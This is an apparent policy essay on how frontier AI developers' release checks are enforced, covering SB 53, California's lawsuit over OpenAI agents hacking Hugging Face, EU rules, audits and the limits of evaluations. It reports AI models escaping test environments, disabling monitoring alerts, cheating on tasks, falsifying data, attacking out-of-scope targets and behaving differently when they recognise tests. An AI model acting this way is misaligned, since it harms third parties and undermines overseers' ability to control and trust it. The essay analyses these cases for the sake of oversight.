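Suppose finishing a check delays a new model by a week and costs the developer $10 million. This is a rough estimate, but probably not too high for a leading company. It is about a week's revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, and about 1% of a week's revenue for one that takes in $50 billion a year. A $1 million penalty would be only a tenth of the cost of waiting, even if the state caught every violation. The $10 million maximum in the earlier draft would only have matched that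 cost. Most of the company's incentive to wait would have to come from its own expected loss from a dangerous release, *pH*.

The penalty could work much better for duties that take little effort. Once staff have assessed a model, publishing a tier might take a few hours, and outsiders can easily see that it is missing. A company would be unlikely to risk $1 million to save so little work, so OpenAI more likely thought it did not need to publish the tiers, or that nobody would enforce the requirement.

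SB 53 does not say how to count violations. A court could impose up to $3 million if it counted one violation for each release without tiers, or up to $9 million if it counted each of the three risks with defined tiers separately. Even the higher amount is less than the assumed cost of one week's delay.

### Why the July incident fell outside SB 53

OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but the attack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was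 designed to elicit. A lawyer might argue that a hacking evaluation is not designed to elicit deception, but would still have to prove the deception and the greater risk.

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which probably would have included the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would have to report more, but reporting alone would not let the state stop a test or a release.

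California can already order driverless cars off its roads. In November 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to take its cars off the state's freeways immediately after a series of traffic violations. Lansing (2026) says in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* that Waymo then voluntarily took its cars off highways in its other markets. SB 53 gives no California official comparable power over an AI model.

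### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

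Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped it, and broke its own internal policies. He says the company meanwhile assured customers and the public that it strictly controlled such tests. The allegations resemble the Boeing case in that the checks existed on paper, and the question is what staff did when those checks interfered with their work.

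California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, any profits from the practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would be $200,000 for each defendant. But in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people a company had misled. Counted that way, a million misled users would mean penalties of up to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

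Court orders could matter more than any money OpenAI had to pay, because a judge could forbid certain tests unless the company had specified monitoring in place. The state would first have to win its case or persuade the judge to issue such an order before trial.

### Eighty incidents and 27 disclosures

OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint. If both numbers count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of them, but the count given to investigators may have included minor or more recent events. OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report most of these incidents, because the law defines reportable incidents so narrowly. The gap would still support Bonta's claim if the company's public statements misled people about how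 well it controlled its models.

Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. The state says it received little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A subpoena gives the attorney general a right to ask for internal records, which SB 53 does not, but a company can resist one for months. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to produce documents and make employees testify, which could show who knew about the warnings in May and June.

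Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which supports his point that the problem is widespread but doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

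Bonta also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, citing its October report that models in use inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A company that expects its reports to become evidence has a reason to publish fewer of them. Financial reporting has a similar problem, as companies that disclosed weak financial controls were more likely to be penalised when their accounts turned out to be wrong. Regulators can reduce this problem by making disclosure compulsory and penalising companies that stay silent more heavily than those that report honestly.

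### What the choice of law suggests

Bonta's title page cites two general laws but not SB 53, the state's only law written for this kind of company. The most likely reason is that SB 53 did not fit the facts. SB 53 might still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, including violations of other statutes, and SB 53 by its own terms does not limit remedies under existing law.

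General law is useful to an enforcer because it covers testing as well as release, doesn't depend on what a company chose to promise, and allows a court to change how the company operates. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple". His point was that nobody may build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards.

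But general law does not tell a developer beforehand which safeguards are proper. A drug maker can look up the tests a batch must pass, while an AI developer would have to guess what a judge might later consider adequate, and the judge would have no agreed technical standard to apply. The state also sued four months after the attack, and only because the attack had become public. A skipped check that did no visible harm would probably never have reached a court.

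Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too. In the same month, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control systems they themselves call potentially catastrophic. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties, as the state can, and they must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. That may be difficult for groups mainly concerned about a future disaster. If they can show such a loss, they can ask for court orders even when the attorney general has decided not to act.

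At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over harm that its chatbot allegedly did to users. Florida, which sued in June, accuses the company of putting speed to market ahead of repeated warnings from internal and external experts, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. These cases could make a careless release more expensive, and so raise *H*, even though they are not about tests for catastrophic risks.

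### The European Union

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Under the Act, developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Most can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model.

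The Commission has much stronger powers than California has under SB 53. It can demand documents and get access to a model, then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

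For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. That would deter the company from skipping a check to save $10 million if the chance of being fined were above about 0.7%. The Commission may well impose much smaller fines. It has started with requests for information, which will reveal little about deterrence until a company refuses to answer or the answers lead to a penalty.

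The biggest uncertainty is whether these powers cover models that are not yet on the market. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. On a narrow reading, the Commission could do nothing about a model like those involved in the July attack until the developer offered it to customers in Europe. On a broader reading, a developer that already sells powerful models has to manage risks throughout a model's life. The code of practice also asks its signatories to assess risks during development. OpenAI's compliance document mostly covers released models, but includes internal ones "in some cases", when the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

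The answer would determine which release checks the Commission can enforce. On the narrow reading, it could still ask how OpenAI tested a model that is now on sale, but it could not intervene when staff let a dangerous evaluation continue or when a company gave its employees a model that had failed a check.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. A permanent staff could notice problems such as missing risk tiers without waiting for a watchdog group to point them out. However, the maximum penalty would still be less than a third of what the assumed week's delay would cost.

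Illinois has included an audit requirement, as the earlier draft of SB 53 did. An auditor could look at test logs and internal messages that state officials would not see in published reports. As the Gujarat experiment showed, the results may depend heavily on whether the developer can choose and pay a lenient auditor and whether anyone rechecks the auditor's work.

The US government has so far relied on persuasion. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released a preview that month and the full model in July. It may have been complying with the request, but developers also stagger releases for their own reasons. Companies have reason to comply with such requests because the government buys AI and can regulate it later. But a request sets no standard that other companies must meet, and the public may not learn what officials were worried about.

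Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what else they would require:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
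- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the regulator block a dangerous model, but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to follow.

The MONITOR Act would create a true release gate, but its value would depend on what the regulator tested and how often it granted exceptions. The gate would also come too late to prevent an incident during development. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could see problems at that stage, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors watch a plant while it runs. But most of that bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and none of the three proposals had become law by early December.

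### Private reviewers

Until governments have their own inspectors, private organisations will do most of the outside checking. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

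METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious weakness in a release check, because a more capable model could be dangerous and still get the same reassuring result. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

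The review shows that an outsider with access can find problems and report them publicly. But METR depended on Anthropic for access and could not make the company fix its monitoring or delay a model, so it is not an outside enforcer. A regulator could add enforcement by requiring developers to respond to METR's findings before a release.

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. They would have to be independent of the developer and would get deep but secure access to non-public information. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The lowest covers particular systems over a limited period, while the highest requires continuous checking designed to work even if the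 company tries to deceive the auditors.

These levels would help readers tell a brief review from a thorough one, which is difficult when a developer discloses in its system card only that outside experts tested a model. Audits at the higher levels could also catch skipping that published documents don't show, such as a shortened test or a warning that staff ignored. But while audits are voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can choose a lower level or no audit.

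## How far the evidence carries over to AI

Aviation, drug manufacturing and accounting have had outside enforcers for decades, while AI developers are only starting to get them. How well evidence from these industries applies to AI depends on how closely releasing a model resembles releasing an aircraft or a batch of tablets.

| Feature of AI releases | Also true of older industries? | Skipping | Enforcement |
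|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is expensive | Yes | More likely | Harder, because penalties must be larger |
| Much of the harm falls on outsiders | Yes | More likely | Slightly easier, because victims may report it |
| The company runs its own checks | Yes | More likely | Harder, because the company holds the evidence |
| Managers can waive a check | Often | More likely | Easier if every waiver leaves a record |
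| The developer writes the standard and can change it | Rarely | More likely | Harder, because a new rule can make a doubtful release compliant |
| Releases are few and each model is new | Rarely | Less likely to become a habit | Harder, because there is little history for comparison |
| Staff use models before release | Rarely | More likely | Harder, because there is no single moment to guard |
| A handful of companies build the leading models | Sometimes | Less likely if someone is watching | Easier, because an enforcer can watch them all |
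| Tests may miss the danger | Less often | More likely, because staff may see little point in them | Harder, because a pass proves little |

The shared features are the ones in the cost model, so its main prediction should hold for AI too: developers will skip expensive checks when they bear little of the harm and are unlikely to be caught. Victims can sometimes help an enforcer. For example, OpenAI did not know that its own models had attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face announced the attack.

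### Habit, history and timing

The Bedford pilots had skipped their control check more than 170 times before the crash. A developer releases only a few major models a year, so its staff have fewer chances to learn that a release check seldom finds anything. Habit may matter more in everyday monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model continued 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. A monitoring system flagged 34 of the results for serious misbehaviour and about 7,400 for minor problems. Someone seeing more than 200 minor alerts for every serious one could easily come to expect the next alert to be harmless.

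Because each model is new, developers also have little experience to check their judgements against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, supports its assessment partly by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing "very low" alignment risk. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low because of incidents during hacking tests. The comparison with Fable 5 was reasonable, but a developer that is too optimistic about one model may repeat the error with the next.

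Unlike an aircraft, which can't hurt passengers until it flies, a model can do damage while it is still in the laboratory. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, lists three ways: thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals its developers never intended. Tests just before a public launch come too late to prevent any of these. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing, fits METR's argument. OpenAI has since added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. Developers can therefore require checks at earlier stages, but an enforcer would have to monitor several of them.

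Resident inspectors are more practical for AI than for drugs because there are few developers. METR found twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks, while the FDA has more than 4,000 drug plants to inspect. Placing ten inspectors at each of the twelve companies would take 120 people. An enforcer could also require developers to store an exact copy of each model version, which would let outsiders repeat a disputed test months later. Drug makers keep reserve samples for the same purpose, but those samples age and run out.

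### Whether the tests measure the danger

A laboratory that tests drug tablets knows which ingredient to measure and can check its instrument against a standard solution. Testers have no comparable standard for measuring an AI model's ability to carry out a cyberattack. If they give the model poor tools or badly worded instructions, it may fail at something it could do for a more skilful user.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared older models on dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge, scoring 70 to 75% on a set of questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. An enforcer who requires only "a chemistry test" could get a test of knowledge alone, which would have rated the two models as equally risky, or a test of refusals alone, which would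 have missed what o1 could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

Even a careful outside test may not give a usable number. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. If a rule had required extra safeguards above 40 hours, whether the model needed them would have depended on how METR scored cheating. METR considered none of the figures robust, and relied partly on other evidence to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

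Enforcement helps much less when a test is weak. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous and developers skip the test for half of their releases. If the test detects 90% of dangerous models, 0.55% of releases will be dangerous, and perfect enforcement would cut that to 0.1%. If the test detects only 20%, perfect enforcement would cut the figure from 0.9% to 0.8%. The records would show full compliance in both cases. Ontario's hospitals similarly reported near-universal use of the surgical checklist without a clear fall in deaths.

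### When models recognise a test

AI models can often tell a test from real work, whereas a tablet dissolves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. These figures may overstate how often models notice tests unprompted, because the researchers asked the models directly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly US levels within months.

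Models' ability to recognise tests would distort results most if they behaved well only during tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will see a rate of 1%, and if it recognises 95% of them, they will see 0.1%. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

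The evidence on whether models behave this way is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential*, a 2026 paper on the validity of AI tests, cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often after researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

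Safety tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. All six made worse decisions in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its decisions, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

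Anthropic's published results don't show which error is more common. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of a test had affected the model's behavior, up from 36% or less for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

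### What to do with an inconclusive result

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% and 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

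In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, the model Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have behaved better if it had thought the targets were real. AISI did not excuse the behavior on these grounds, because models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

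A drug maker can't release a batch if its strength test is inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Under the drug rule, that model's release would have had to wait. But if every new model recognises its tests, applying the rule strictly would stop all releases, while ignoring the problem would make the check a formality. A regulator could instead allow a limited release with closer monitoring until someone devises a better test.

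Better tests seem possible. OpenAI's simulation used real coding tasks, and Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in only 9.6% of them. When a second model had to choose between the original record and Astra's simulated version, it mistook the simulation for the real one 43% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra also received fewer than half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, even among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. But the tasks came from OpenAI employees, so outsiders would need the company's help to run such a test.

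Testers mostly read a model's reasoning to detect whether it recognizes that it is being tested, and this method may become less reliable. In one experiment, OpenAI told models to change how they wrote their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words. Among reasoning of similar length, Astra managed this 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with more control over its reasoning could more easily leave out what testers are looking for. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends that policymakers ensure that models' reasoning stays readable, give independent evaluators standard access, and strengthen safeguards after release.

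### Whether outside evaluators can keep up

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, evaluators say they sometimes get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several groups may share one connection to it, with capped usage. Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a hacking test based on unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the test, and they would need replacing once they became public.

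Lack of time can keep evaluators from checking the fix for a problem they found. In April 2026, AISI found a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed this with its own outside testers. The fix may well have worked, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not verify before the release that the final version was secure.

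Even with more money and staff, evaluators would still depend on AI companies for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. METR discloses in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluator with a legal right of access could be more demanding, though it would still need enough time and computing power.

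Auditors who examine a whole company are scarcer still. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that the best current practice reaches only the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and that the top two are not yet feasible. They want the number of auditors to grow quickly but worry that quality will suffer, so they propose a body like the PCAOB to supervise the auditors. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a model or its software changes. A law requiring high-level audits next year would probably increase the number of reports faster than the number of people able to write good ones.

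### Who should write the standards

Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, says SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. This view is compatible with outside checks. Ball is one of the many authors listed on *Frontier AI Auditing*, though not all of them endorse everything in it.

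The problems with testing give this position considerable support. Four days before the experiment on Fable 5.2, peralice published evidence that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested. A legal standard based on that finding would have been out of date within days. Tests also stop being useful once every model does well on them. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking". A fixed test could also hold back useful models, especially if it makes them look more dangerous than they are in real use.

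Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that companies writing their own will converge on the weakest. The example she considers most important is Anthropic's compliance document under SB 53, which defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the document, because it requires so little.

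AI companies have both tightened and loosened their own rules. OpenAI added tests before internal use in 2026, after a serious incident and under close public attention. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because competitors were moving ahead. Self-written rules may therefore tighten after a scandal and loosen under competition. Gallagher's examples can't show which effect is stronger over time, because the Midas Project looks for broken and weakened promises.

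She suggests copying accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards and the SEC oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that the government set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. These bodies could update tests faster than a legislature could. But if developers could choose among them, they might compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did when the plants they audited hired them.

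Rules about procedure could give both sides much of what they want. Like the judge in the Barr case, a regulator could let the developer design the test but require it to commit to the test, the number of runs, the scoring method and the pass mark before seeing any results. The developer could switch to a better test for the next model, but could not change the rules after a bad result. The two sides would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Technical knowledge can inform the choice of a risk level, but much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, which is a good reason not to leave that choice to the developer.

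### Which mechanisms should transfer best

Nobody has compared these mechanisms at AI developers, so this ranking, from most to least promising, is a judgement. It is based on how well the conditions that made each mechanism work elsewhere also hold in AI.

1. **Retests by evaluators whom the developer neither chooses nor pays.** Outsiders can repeat a test on an exact copy of a model, and can replace the test when it stops working. The Gujarat experiment provides unusually strong evidence for the general approach, although measuring smoke is much easier than measuring a model's intentions.
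2. **Resident inspectors with access to records.** There are few enough companies to watch continuously, and inspectors on site could follow training and internal use. Occasional visits would work less well, because a company may develop and use a new model between them.
3. **A regulator's power to hold back a model.** The cost of a hold grows with the value of the release, so it can deter a rich company that would hardly notice a small fine. But a hold can stop only the faults that the tests find, and it would have to cover internal use as well as public release.
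4. **Protection for insiders.** Employees can report a rushed test or an ignored warning even when nobody has a reliable test for the danger itself. OpenAI's staff reportedly warned about poor monitoring months before the July attack. The drawback is that only a few people may know about a problem, which makes it easy to identify whoever reported it.
5. **Personal certification.** A named person who risks a career has a reason to refuse a bad release. A Qualified Person can compare a drug batch with its specification, however, while someone certifying a model has no agreed standard to apply.
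6. **Fines after a violation.** These work best for simple duties such as publishing a result. For expensive checks, weak tests add to the problem of small fines, because they make it hard to prove that a company released something dangerous.
7. **Internal commitment alone.** Michigan's intensive care units could see within months that their precautions were preventing infections. AI developers can get similar feedback on minor misbehaviour, but they can't wait for enough catastrophes to learn whether their most important checks work.
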